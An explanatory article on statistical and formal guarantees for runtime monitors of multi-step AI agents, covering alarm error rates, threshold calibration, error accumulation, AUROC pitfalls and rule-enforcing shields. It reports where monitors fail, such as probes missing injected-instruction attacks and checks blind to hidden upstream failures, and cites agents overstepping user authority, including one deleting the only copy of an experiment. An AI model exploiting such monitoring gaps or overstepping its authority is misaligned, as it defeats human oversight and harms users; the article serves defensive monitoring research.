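# Statistical runtime guarantees for monitoring multi-step AI agents

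## What a monitor of an AI agent does and what a guarantee about it says

An AI agent is a program, today usually a large language model with access to tools, that carries out a request through a series of actions, such as searching a database, running code or sending an email. It reads the result of each action before choosing the next. A runtime monitor is a second program that follows the agent while it works and intervenes when something seems to be going wrong. A statistical runtime guarantee is a bound on the monitor's error rate, such as "at most 5% of good runs will set off an alarm", that has been proved under stated assumptions.

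Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learn then Bet* that agents now run for hundreds of steps with little or no human supervision. The people who deploy them often rely on turn limits and keyword filters. These safeguards may stop runs that would have succeeded and let failing ones continue, and nobody knows beforehand how often.

A run is everything from the user's request to the end of the work. Chen and colleagues write the history up to step $t$ as the request, followed by the agent's reasoning, action and observation at each step so far. Without the reasoning, the history is $Z_t = (O_0, A_1, O_1, \ldots, A_t, O_t)$, where $O_0$ is the request, $A_t$ is an action such as a tool call, and $O_t$ is what the tool returned. A step is one action and its observation, and the horizon $H$ is the largest number of steps a run may have. People judge the complete run as good or bad,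 often only in hindsight, but the monitor has to decide at step $t$ using only $Z_t$.

A monitor decides whether to raise an alarm using a judge, a fallible model that scores the run so far, with higher scores meaning more suspicious. The judge may be a language model instructed to grade each step, a classifier trained on harmful text, or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the agent's internal activations. The simplest monitor compares every score with a fixed threshold, λ, and raises an alarm at the first step whose score exceeds it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studied this rule using scores that measure safety, so the alarm goes off when a score drops too low. The paper found the rule competitive with more elaborate monitors on mathematical reasoning and on conversations with hostile users.

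When a monitor raises an alarm, the operator can end the run, block the one step and let the agent continue, or bring in a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent that uses all three responses. A classifier checks risky actions before they execute. If it blocks one, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and turns to the user, or terminates the process if no user is present. The choice of response determines how much work a false alarm wastes. Ending a long run wastes the whole run, while blocking one step usually leads to a single retry.

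Asking a person for approval is safe only if the person reads the question carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one planted dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts. The testers caught 13.6% of the planted commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Real users may do better, since the testers were not working on their own code and Anthropic was making the case for its own classifier. Still, it is unrealistic for a proof to assume that human review is always correct.

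### An assistant with three rules

The running example in *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) is an assistant that sends email and moves money on a user's behalf. If we add a horizon of 20 tool calls, it is a good test case for almost every method in the field. The assistant must obey three rules: never email personal data to an address that is not on an approved list, never transfer more than a fixed cap to any one recipient in a day, and send nothing further once the user revokes its access.

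A short program can check the cap if it has a running total for each recipient and a reliable clock. Checking for revocation takes one bit of memory. The rule about personal data is harder to check because only half of it, the approved list, is a lookup. The other half depends on meaning, and only a fallible judge can decide whether a phrase like "the tenant on the third floor who was late again" counts as personal data.

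Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay the month's invoices and confirm each payment by email. At step 14, the assistant drafts a confirmation to an unapproved address, and the draft quotes an older thread that contains an employee's home address. The judge gives the draft a score of 0.71. If λ is 0.8, the monitor lets the email through. Lowering λ to 0.6 would stop it, but would also stop a harmless email that scored 0.65 because it contained the company's street address.

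### Two errors, and why a good judge is not a guarantee

The false alarm rate is the probability that a good run triggers at least one alarm. The miss rate is the probability that a bad run triggers none. Some authors, including Ray, count single actions instead of runs, which changes the rates enough that a stated rate means little without its unit.

Both rates are conditional on whether the run was actually bad, which makes them easy to misread. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs are bad, and a monitor catches all of them but has a 5% false alarm rate. It raises 100 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so about five in six of its alarms are false.

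A bound on one error is also worthless without some knowledge of the other, since a monitor can avoid all false alarms by never raising an alarm, or all misses by blocking everything. The latter happened when Ray calibrated 23 judges on the same small collection of harmless and violating requests, aiming for a miss rate of at most 5%. The certificate was valid, but all 23 resulting thresholds blocked everything. With the target relaxed to 10%, the certificate was again valid, but the language model Gemma-2-9B blocked 78% of the harmless requests while missing 1% of violations.

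A judge can have a high AUROC and still miss most bad runs at the threshold an operator uses. AUROC, the usual measure of a judge, is the probability that a random bad case gets a higher score than a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested probes on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results carry hidden malicious instructions. One probe reached an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold Gao had fixed beforehand for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. This can happen because AUROC averages over all thresholds, while an operator uses only one, set high enough to keep false alarms rare. If a few good runs score very high, λ has to be above them, and it may then be above nearly all the bad runs too.

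Gao's test was harsh because it grouped ten attempts at the same task and counted an alarm on any safe attempt as a false alarm for the whole group. The detector caught none of the 38 unsafe cases. Gao had required 40 in advance, but with two more cases the detector would still have missed at least 38 of 40.

Calibrated scores don't help much either. Calibration means, for example, that exactly 30% of all partial runs with a score of 0.3 end badly. This is useful, but it doesn't determine how often a good run will cross 0.8 at some point in 20 steps. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *E-valuator* that calibration in this sense implies no bound on false alarms.

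A measured error rate comes closer to a guarantee. Anthropic reported that its classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. That 17% is nine actions, so a standard 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 9% to about 30%. The miss rate was 11% on the planted commands in the later study, because those commands were different. A guarantee has to allow for the small sample and state how the next run relates to the runs already measured.

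### Three kinds of claim

To choose the threshold λ, a team collects a calibration set of n runs that somebody has labelled good or bad. Which runs end up in the set is partly chance, so another week's logs would have produced a different threshold and therefore a different error rate. Published guarantees differ mainly in how they treat this randomness.

The weakest guarantee is an average over calibration sets. For the assistant, it might read: "If we drew a new calibration set, set the threshold from it and then watched one new good run, the chance of an alarm would be at most 5%." Conformal risk control gives guarantees of this form. Suppose half of all possible calibration sets lead to a false alarm rate of 2% and the other half to 8%. The average is 5%, so the guarantee holds, but a team with a set from the second half has a false alarm rate of 8% for as long as it keeps the threshold.

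A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee limits to δ the probability of drawing an unlucky calibration set, one that yields a threshold whose error rate exceeds the tolerated rate α. With both α and δ at 5%, the guarantee is that, with probability at least 95% over the draw of the calibration set, the installed threshold raises an alarm on at most 5% of good runs. Schirmer and colleagues note that this requires a more cautious threshold and usually a larger calibration set. They favour a PAC guarantee when a single violation has serious consequences and labelled data are plentiful. A PAC guarantee also implies an average guarantee at the level α + δ, which here is 10%.

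The third claim involves no probability: "Whatever transfers the agent proposes, and in whatever order, no recipient receives more than the cap in a day, provided the running totals and the clock are correct." It holds for every possible run, even if an attacker dictates every proposal, so it needs no calibration set and no assumption about where runs come from. It does depend on correct inputs. Ray proves claims of this type relative to an oracle, meaning a source of always-correct answers to questions such as "is this recipient over the cap?". A ledger comes close to being an oracle for the cap, and a flag comes close for revocation, but there is no oracle for personal data. If a judge with a 10% miss rate is used instead, the proof still covers every email the judge flags, but it doesn't cover the 10% or so of emails containing personal data that the judge misses.

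### Exchangeability

The average claim and the PAC claim both need an assumption that connects the calibration runs to the next run, usually exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes a sequence as exchangeable when it is equally likely to appear in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool.

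Suppose a team records the highest score in each of 19 good runs. If the next good run is exchangeable with these, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it exceeds all the others at most one time in 20. Setting λ to the largest of the 19 scores therefore gives an average false alarm rate of at most 5%, for any judge and any distribution of scores. The same argument explains Ray's block-everything thresholds. Each calibration used 17 or 18 violating requests (half of 35), and a 5% bound on misses requires at least 19, however good the judge is.

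Exchangeability holds, for instance, when a team pools 2,000 logged runs of one version of the assistant, labels a random 500 and applies the threshold to others from the same pool. It failed in Gao's experiment because the tasks changed, even though the code and thresholds were frozen. Two of the monitors had thresholds meant for 10% false alarms but produced 18.7% and 20.0% on the test tasks. The lower figure is 14 alarms in 75 cases, and the probability of 14 or more would have been about 0.0017 if calibration and test cases had come from one distribution.

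Chen and colleagues require only that good runs be exchangeable with good runs and bad runs with bad runs, so the proportion of bad runs can change without invalidating their guarantee. PAC guarantees need a stronger assumption because, as Angelopoulos and colleagues explain, the distribution of the calibration scores must approach the true distribution as n grows. Independent draws ensure this, but exchangeability alone does not.

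Even where the assumption holds, the resulting rate is an average over all runs, and the rate for a particular kind of run can be much higher. In Gao's test, a judge that worked from visible text raised false alarms on 2.7% of all cases at the 5% setting, but on 14.3% of those set in the messaging application Slack.

### Where the tools come from, and why agents strain them

Conformal prediction, the subject of the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues, turns the scores of any model into decisions with an error bound that is valid for small samples and any distribution. PAC thresholds use the same calibration scores but add a safety margin against an unlucky draw of calibration data. Sequential testing measures evidence as the wealth of a player in a betting game. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) surveys how such evidence,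 which can take the form of an e-process, stays valid whenever one chooses to look or stop. Shielding comes from formal verification. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) turns a rule in temporal logic into a program that keeps a learning system from breaking the rule, regardless of how the system works internally. This requires an approximate model of which actions are unsafe when.

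Researchers developed many of the statistical methods for single predictions, such as one label for one image. An agent's run differs from a single prediction in ways that affect the proofs.

The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of steps in a run. Gao calculates that if each step of a good run has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40.1% over 10 steps and 64.2% over 20. A monitor that looks excellent when judged one step at a time would therefore interrupt nearly two thirds of the email assistant's good full-length runs.

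Steps also depend on earlier steps. The judge's score at step 12 is based on almost the same text as its score at step 11, so Sadhuka and colleagues do not treat the scores within a run as independent samples. For the same reason, twenty steps from one run should not be counted as 20 calibration examples. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) concludes that the whole run is the right statistical unit for an agent with tools. The counting argument above uses this unit, since it takes only the highest score from each run.

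Finally, the monitor's interventions change what the agent does next. If the monitor blocks an email, the agent will try something else or, as He, Desai and colleagues (2026) observe in *Soteria*, may be left with no principled way to recover. The calibration runs were recorded without a monitor, so they contain none of this behaviour. When Ray reran the same tasks with and without a monitor that blocked suspicious calls, some attacks succeeded only when the monitor was on.

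## Deciding what is to be guaranteed, and how errors add up over steps

A team that wants a guarantee first has to choose the event whose probability it will bound and the unit for counting it. For the email assistant, the unit could be a single tool call, a whole run, or a user's task, which may take several runs if the system retries after a failure. A false alarm rate of 5% per tool call allows an average of one false alarm per full-length run of 20 steps. A rate of 5% per run allows one interrupted run in 20, and a rate of 5% per task allows one interrupted task in 20, even when a task takes three runs.

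The sensible unit to count is usually whatever an alarm disrupts. The operator should count runs if an alarm ends the run, or tasks if the alarm also leads a person to review the user's whole request. A per-step rate is informative mainly when the monitor blocks a single call and the agent has to do no more than retry it.

Misses need more care, because a late alarm can count as a success. Suppose the assistant emails the employee's home address at step 14 and the monitor raises an alarm at step 17. The usual definition doesn't count this as a miss, because the run was bad and triggered an alarm, but the address has already been sent. Ray avoids this by calling an episode unsafe as soon as one executed action completes a violation. A guarantee about irreversible harm should bound the probability of that event. If a run is only heading towards a useless answer, an alarm at step 17 still saves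 some work, so the usual definition is fine.

### From a step rate to a run rate

Suppose a good run has $n$ steps and the monitor has a probability $p$ of raising a false alarm at each of them. The run stays free of alarms only if every step does. If the steps are independent, this has probability $(1-p)^n$, so

$$\Pr(\text{at least one false alarm}) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at 5%, this is the source of the earlier figures of 40.1% for 10 steps and 64.2% for 20.

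Without independence, only a range is available. Write $E_i$ for a false alarm at step $i$. The run has an alarm whenever $E_1$ occurs, so its false alarm rate is at least $p$. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is also never more than the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. Therefore

$$p \;\le\; \Pr(E_1 \cup \dots \cup E_n) \;\le\; \min(1, np).$$

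With a 5% step rate and 20 steps, the run rate can be anywhere from 5% to 100%. A judge that reacts to one customer's writing style might raise an alarm at every step of 5% of runs and never in the others, so its run rate is 5%. Another judge might flag only the one payment in each run, whichever of the 20 steps it falls on. Its step rate is also 5%, but it interrupts every run, so its run rate is 100%. Gao points out that collecting more data on single steps cannot settle which case applies, because the step rate doesn't contain that information.

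The union bound can also be used in reverse. To keep the run rate at 5% over 20 steps, however the steps depend on each other, a team can allow each step a rate of 5%/20 = 0.25%. This is only slightly stricter than necessary if the steps are independent, since 0.256% would then be enough, but it is much too strict when alarms cluster. With the writing-style judge, a step rate of 5% would have been acceptable, which is 20 times higher. The stricter rate requires a higher threshold, so more bad runs go undetected, and it takes far more calibration data to establish. Calibrating on the highest score in each whole run avoids this unnecessary strictness, because that score already reflects any dependence between steps.

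False alarms also add up over retries. If each run has a 5% false alarm rate and a task takes three runs, the chance of at least one false alarm during the task is 14.3% if the runs are independent, and at most 15% even if they are not.

When misses tend to occur together, a monitor is less likely to catch a bad run at some point, but more likely to stop every bad step in it. Suppose a run contains three forbidden emails and the judge has a 10% chance of missing each one. The chance that it misses all three is 0.1% if the misses are independent, but 10% if the same phrasing causes a miss every time. For an agent, the 10% figure is probably closer to the truth, because the judge reads much the same text at each step. The chance that at least one email gets out is 27.1% if the misses are independent and 10% if they always coincide.

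### How agents' own errors accumulate

The same arithmetic is a common first model of the agent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from an agent that gets each step right with probability $p$, independently, and can never repair a mistake. It completes $t$ steps with probability $p^t$, and its chance of success falls to $s$ at about $\ln s/\ln p$ steps. That chance drops below one half at 69 steps if accuracy per step is 99%, and at 693 steps if it is 99.9%.

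Real agents violate both assumptions. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a dictionary that maps common words to numbers. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, and almost all the models got the first turn right. Yet when answering without intermediate reasoning, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also declined, so $p$ was not constant.

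To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation history to control how many of the earlier answers were wrong. Models did worse at turn 100 when the history contained more errors. Very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect after a clean history but still got worse after a faulty one. This is good evidence that errors cause further errors, because the researchers set the number of errors themselves. The effect vanished in Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. That is encouraging for current agents, most of which reason before they act. However, the test scored each addition separately from the running total, whereas in a real run an early mistake, such as deleting a file, can have lasting effects even if the agent reasons carefully afterwards.

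The kind of step matters too. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that where the model failed to keep the running total correct, it could still maintain a counter that it wrote out and increased by one each time.

Evidence from realistic tasks also suggests that errors are contagious, but it is harder to interpret. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, with human annotators marking where each run first went wrong. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Contagion, where one error leads to another, would produce this pattern, but so would a mixture of easy tasks, where nearly every step is right, and hard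 ones, where many are wrong.

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, removes much of that ambiguity by comparing runs of the same model on the same task. The data cover 22 models that each attempted 108 tool-use tasks three times, including 515 combinations of model and task with both a success and a failure. Lee calls a tool call off-path if most successful runs of the task did not use that tool, so an off-path call is not necessarily a mistake. After an off-path call, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off-path. Task difficulty can't easily explain this, but an odd search result early in a run could cause several later calls to be off-path.

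For a given rate of wrong steps, clustering makes runs without errors more common. The software engineering figures from Rahman and colleagues imply that about 4.8% of steps are wrong in the long run, if the chance of an error depends only on whether the previous step was wrong. If errors at this rate were independent, 63% of 20-step runs would contain at least one. With clustering, only 47% do, although those runs contain more errors on average.

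*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks but 22.2% of tasks about four times as long. Independent errors at a constant rate would give 0.758⁴, or 33.0%. The paper treats the shortfall as a sign of positively correlated errors, but correlation at a constant error rate would have raised success above 33.0%. The shortfall therefore requires later steps to go wrong more often than earlier ones. Small early mistakes may spoil later steps, but the longer context or harder steps in the long tasks could also be responsible.

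The hazard is the rate of failure among runs that have not yet failed. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that it is constant per minute of the time a person would need for the task. Each agent would then have a half-life, and doubling the length of a task would square the probability of success. Later data have gone against this hypothesis. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the length at which it succeeds half the time. A constant hazard would make it 3.1 times shorter. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ord had concluded by 2026 that hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

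Even that fall in hazard may be an artefact of mixing tasks, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues. Suppose runs of half the tasks fail at a rate of 20% per step and runs of the other half at 1%. Each run's hazard stays constant, but the average falls from 10.5% to about 1.3% after 20 steps because nearly all the surviving runs are on the easy tasks.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports on a dataset of 10,664 runs, in which constant-rate decay was the best fit for 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, strong models were almost perfect up to some critical length, after which performance dropped sharply. Calibrating on short runs would not reveal this drop. The evidence as a whole doesn't support any single formula for extrapolating from short runs to long ones, so a guarantee for 200-step runs needs calibration runs of that length.

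An agent's chance of completing a long task depends heavily on whether it can recover from errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model in which each step of a clean run has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and each step after an error has a 5% chance of turning it into irreversible failure. Without recovery, about 10% of runs get through 100 steps without irreversible failure. If the agent has a 25% chance of recovering at each step after an error, about 60% do. The model's probabilities are invented, but the sensitivity to recovery is plausible. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues examined, agents went on to solve the task after a first mistake only 30.5% of the time. The rate was 72% in software engineering, where failing tests expose errors, and 19% in computer use.

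Wang and colleagues also traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that the error typically occurred about 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A monitor that read this evidence would often have had time to intervene. However, a language model annotated the runs. The study also included no successful runs, so it is unclear how often such evidence appears in them.

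### Failures that the final answer does not show

Checking only the final answer seems to avoid the accumulation of false alarms, since each run then offers just one opportunity for an alarm. But it leaves out failures that occurred on the way. *ToolChain-CRC* makes the gap explicit. Let $A=1$ if the system accepts the run, $V=1$ if the final answer is visibly wrong, and $U=1$ if something failed upstream, such as a retrieval that doesn't support the answer. The run has failed if either $U$ or $V$ is 1, which can be written as $R = V + (1-V)U$. Multiplying by $A$ and averaging over runs gives

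$$\mathbb{E}[AR] = \mathbb{E}[AV] + \mathbb{E}[A(1-V)U].$$

A check on final answers can bound $\mathbb{E}[AV]$. The remainder, $\mathbb{E}[A(1-V)U]$, is the share of runs that the system accepts with a good answer and a hidden failure. Suppose that, out of 1,000 runs, the email assistant delivers a wrong payment summary in 30 and a correct summary after leaking an address in another 50. The check measures a 3% failure rate when the true rate is 8%. More data on final answers will not reveal the difference unless leaks affect the summaries.

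*ToolChain-CRC* tests this on a scripted question-answering agent, with a target of at most 8% accepted failures. After retrieval became harder, accepted failures were 12.2% with a threshold calibrated on final answers and 1.0% with one calibrated on whole runs. The whole-run threshold also led to slightly fewer interventions (55.0% of runs against 58.8%). In another test, built from a public reading-comprehension dataset, accepted failures were 31.7% with the final-answer threshold and roughly zero with the whole-run threshold, but the whole-run threshold led to interventions much more often (68.4% of runs against 45.1%). Conditions had changed since calibration in both tests, so the blind spot is not the only reason the final-answer thresholds missed the target. The whole-run thresholds still met the target under the same changes.

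The blind spot also exists in real agents. Rahman and colleagues found that 84.1% of failed software and computer-use runs ended on a step that looked correct. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark still scored the run as solved because the agent completed its task. A safety audit of all the runs found 65 unsafe actions, of which 75% were irreversible, and a simple keyword scan missed 77% of them.

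Scoring every step only helps if the judge can recognise an upstream failure. The best of six leading models in the same study found the first mistake in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed computer-use runs. The labels matter just as much. If people label the calibration runs by outcome alone, they will mark the run with the deleted experiment as good, and an alarm on it will count as a false alarm in the resulting guarantee.

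### Why AUROC does not fix an alarm's error rates

In symbols, with $S^+$ for the score of a random bad case and $S^-$ for that of a random good one, the definition of AUROC is

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-).$$

This formula has no threshold, and two judges with the same AUROC can behave very differently once a threshold is set. Suppose one judge gives every bad run a score of 0.7, 92% of good runs a lower score, and the remaining 8% of good runs 0.9. Its AUROC is 0.92, but to keep false alarms to 5%, the operator has to set λ so high that the judge catches no bad runs. Suppose another judge scores 84% of bad runs above every good run and gives the other 16% the same distribution of scores as good runs. Its AUROC is 0.84 + 0.16/2, also 0.92, but at 5% false alarms it catches about 85% of bad runs.

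AUROC also depends on which cases are compared. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that solved one programming task in nine of ten runs and another in one of ten. A predictor that assigns each run the failure rate of its task has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs without reading any of them. Among runs of the same task, its AUROC is 0.5.

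A pooled AUROC can largely reflect differences between tasks and models. In the datasets examined, more than 99.93% of the pairs behind a pooled AUROC came from different tasks or different models, and a predictor that used only past failure rates reached 0.945. Among runs of the same model on the same task, monitors reading the early steps reached only 0.50 to 0.55, while stopping runs early was worthwhile only from about 0.84. In Lee's data, too, successful and failed runs of the same task had indistinguishable tool choices through the first half. These results concern failure at the task, and a forbidden email may well be easier to spot than an approach that won't work. Even so, a team should check that its judge does more than recognise risky kinds of request.

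### Gao's contract and audit

In response, Gao requires teams to specify eight things, called an Operational Validity Contract, before they claim that a score is a usable alarm. The table lists them with the entries for the AgentDojo test.

| Field | What the team has to state | AgentDojo test |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What the score should predict | Whether the agent goes on to carry out the hidden instruction |
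| Observability | What a monitor without access to activations could see | The visible history, up to the tool result with the instruction |
| Identity | What must not appear in both calibration and test data | The user task |
| Timing | When the monitor reads the score | At the first request to the model after that tool result |
| Unit | What an alarm counts against | A security case with ten sampled attempts |
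| Comparator | The rival monitor | Text features, tool data and three forecasts by a larger language model |
| Calibration | The data and rule that set the threshold | The highest score among safe attempts in each of a separate set of cases |
| Cost | What errors and monitoring cost | Alarms on safe attempts against hits on unsafe ones; later costs unmeasured |

Changing any entry changes the claim, and evidence for the old claim supports the new one only under a further assumption. The comparator is included because a probe has to be measured against a monitor that reads the full text. A frozen model's activations are a function of that text, so a probe can make information easier to extract but can't add any.

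Gao applied the contract to four settings. In Models Under Pressure, the monitor judges whether a user's request is high-stakes. In the LASR data, it predicts whether a small Llama model will refuse a request. AgentDojo is the test with hidden instructions, and in ST-WebAgentBench the monitor predicts whether a browser agent will fail a task in customer-management software. The results below are for a monitor that combines activations with visible text. Gao chose thresholds to keep false alarms below 5% or 10% with 95% confidence and required the monitor to catch at least 80% of bad cases at both limits.

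| Setting | Good units for calibration | AUROC | Caught at 5% setting | Caught at 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 69 | 0.957 | 64.2% | 74.2% |
| LASR | 372 | 0.935 | 71.9% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.799 | 2.6% | 57.9% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

None of the four passed, but the reasons differ. ST-WebAgentBench had too few calibration units to support any threshold, so the monitor never raised an alarm, and Gao does not count its zero false alarms as a success. LASR had plenty of data, but at the 5% setting too many bad cases scored no higher than the most suspicious good ones. On AgentDojo, the change of tasks described earlier doubled the false alarm rate at the 10% setting.

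The audit still found a benefit from probes on LASR, where adding activations raised the share of bad cases caught at the 5% setting from 61.3% to 71.9%. LASR also shows that a monitor's AUROC can fall while its detection improves. When Gao retrained the monitor to rank well only in the region below 10% false alarms, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught 81.1% of bad cases instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. This was an exploratory result on test data Gao had already seen, and a similar attempt at the 5% setting made detection worse.

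The probe that caught none of 38 unsafe cases despite an AUROC of 0.922 averaged the activations of the agent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, over the whole request. Of the 82 cases that produced usable data, 75 included a safe attempt and 38 an unsafe one, so 31 counted as both safe and unsafe. The probe's threshold was so high that it raised no false alarms either. At the 10% setting, it caught only four of the 38.

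However, the 0.922 measures how well the probe ranked single attempts, while the zero is a count of cases, each represented by its highest-scoring unsafe attempt. The contrast therefore reflects both the threshold and the change from attempts to cases. Gao's main probe, which read only the last token of the request, had an AUROC of 0.803 by case and caught two of the 38. Neither probe was useful at the 5% setting, although with so few cases, the zero is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%.

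Gao also recalculated the results for different numbers of attempts per case, setting a new threshold each time. At the 5% setting, the monitor that read only visible text caught 35.7% of unsafe cases with one attempt, 19.4% with three, and 5.3% with ten. The trend is rough, because the one-attempt figure rests on only 14 unsafe cases and the mix of cases changes with the number of attempts. But each extra attempt gives a good case another chance to produce a high score, which pushes the threshold up. A team that lets its agent try once therefore can't use an error rate or threshold from a test that allowed ten attempts.

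## Blocking forbidden actions by formal rule

Two of the email assistant's three rules, the transfer cap and the revocation rule, depend only on facts that a program can look up. For rules like these, a shield can replace the judge. A shield checks each proposed action against a formal rule and blocks any action that would break it, so there is no threshold to calibrate.

### From a rule to a shield

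A developer first compiles the rule into an automaton, which is a set of states with a table that gives the next state for each possible action. At least one state is bad, which means the agent has broken the rule, and no action leads out of it. The revocation rule needs three states: access active, access revoked and rule broken. Revoking access moves the automaton from "access active" to "access revoked", and sending anything after that moves it to "rule broken".

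During the run, the shield tracks the current state. When the agent proposes an action, the shield looks up the state that action would lead to. If that state is bad, the shield blocks the action and stays in the current state. Otherwise it allows the action and moves to the new state. The tracked state therefore depends only on actions that took effect.

The transfer cap also needs some arithmetic. Ray's automaton for it keeps a separate running total for each combination of recipient and day, with a trusted clock supplying the day. The shield allows a transfer of $v$ only if the total plus $v$ is at most the cap, and then adds $v$ to the total. With a cap of €1,000, a series of proposals might go like this:

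| Proposed transfer | Total so far | Total if allowed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, €400 to supplier A | €0 | €400 | Allow |
| Monday, €350 to supplier B | €0 | €350 | Allow |
| Monday, €500 to supplier A | €400 | €900 | Allow |
| Monday, €200 to supplier A | €900 | €1,100 | Refuse |
| Monday, €100 to supplier A | €900 | €1,000 | Allow |
| Tuesday, €200 to supplier A | €0 | €200 | Allow |

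The cap holds because every total starts at zero and the shield never allows a transfer that would take a total above €1,000. This proof assumes that the shield handles one proposal at a time. If two requests for €100 arrive together when the total is €900, and the shield checks both before recording either, both will pass and the total will be €1,100.

### Which rules a shield can enforce

The cap and the revocation rule are both safety properties, which loosely means that they forbid something bad from ever happening. The exact definition uses bad prefixes. A bad prefix is the beginning of a run that already breaks the rule, whatever the agent does afterwards. For the cap, any series of transfers that takes a total above €1,000 is a bad prefix. A rule is a safety property if every run that violates it has a bad prefix. In symbols, if $P$ is the set of infinite action sequences that obey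 the rule, $P$ is a safety property when

$$\forall x \notin P \;\; \exists n \;\; \forall y: \; x_{\le n}\,y \notin P,$$

where $x_{\le n}$ stands for the first $n$ actions of $x$, and $y$ for any continuation.

"Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is not a safety property. An agent can violate it by never sending the confirmation, but the violation is not final at any point, because the agent could still send the confirmation next.

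Ray proves that if actions are irreversible, a shield can enforce only safety properties. The proof assumes that a shield must be both sound and transparent. A shield is sound if the actions that take effect obey the rule, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it never blocks or alters anything when the agent's proposals obey the rule. Without the transparency requirement, a shield that refused everything would count as a success. By Ray's theorem, a shield can meet both requirements exactly when the rule is a safety property and an automaton can tell good beginnings of a run from bad ones using the facts available to it.

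The construction above, which runs the automaton and refuses any action that leads to a bad state, proves one direction. For the other, suppose that a shield satisfied both demands for a rule that is not a safety property. Some forbidden run $x$ then has no bad prefix, so every prefix of $x$ is also a prefix of some permitted run. Let the agent propose the actions of $x$ one by one. At every step, the shield's input so far is the same as in some permitted run, so transparency requires it to allow the action. The shield therefore allows all of the forbidden run $x$, which violates soundness. (This last step needs the stronger definition of soundness used here, because Ray's formal definition excludes only bad prefixes.) The conclusion still holds if the shield makes random choices or can replace one action with another.

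Under the payment rule, for example, the shield has to allow or block a payment as soon as the agent proposes it. Blocking the payment may stop an agent that was about to send the confirmation, but once the payment is allowed, the money is gone and the confirmation may never follow. A limit of 20 steps doesn't help, because the agent can stop after paying.

Older theory includes more powerful monitors, called edit automata, which can hold an action back and release it later. An edit automaton enforces the payment rule by holding each payment until its confirmation arrives. A team could get the same effect with a payment tool that queues transfers until they are confirmed. With an ordinary tool, the nearest enforceable rule is "after a payment, allow nothing else until the agent confirms it". This rule is a safety property, but it leaves a payment unconfirmed if the agent stops before confirming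 it.

### Checking the rules themselves

A shield enforces whatever automaton the developer gives it, including a mistaken one. If a typing error leaves the revocation automaton with no way into its "revoked" state, the shield will run normally and never block anything. An obvious check is whether any sequence of actions leads to the rule's bad state.

Ray shows that no program can determine, for every rule, whether the rule can ever fire if the rule language includes two counters that can go up, go down and be compared with zero. Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program, so a developer could write a rule whose automaton imitates a given program step by step and enters the bad state when the program halts. That rule can fire if and only if the program halts, and no general method can decide whether programs halt. A shield could still enforce the rule, since it only has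 to work out the next state.

Caps and quotas avoid this problem because they can be written with simpler rules. In the class of rules that Ray proves analysable, counters only go up, each counter is compared only with fixed numbers, and each recipient's total is independent of the others. Because totals never fall, a checker can treat everything above the cap as a single value. With whole euros and a cap of €1,000, that leaves 1,002 values, namely 0 to 1,000 and "over the cap". Because recipients don't affect one another, any sequence of actions that takes a recipient over the cap would still do so if it contained only the transfers to that recipient. The checker therefore has to examine only one recipient, even if the assistant pays thousands.

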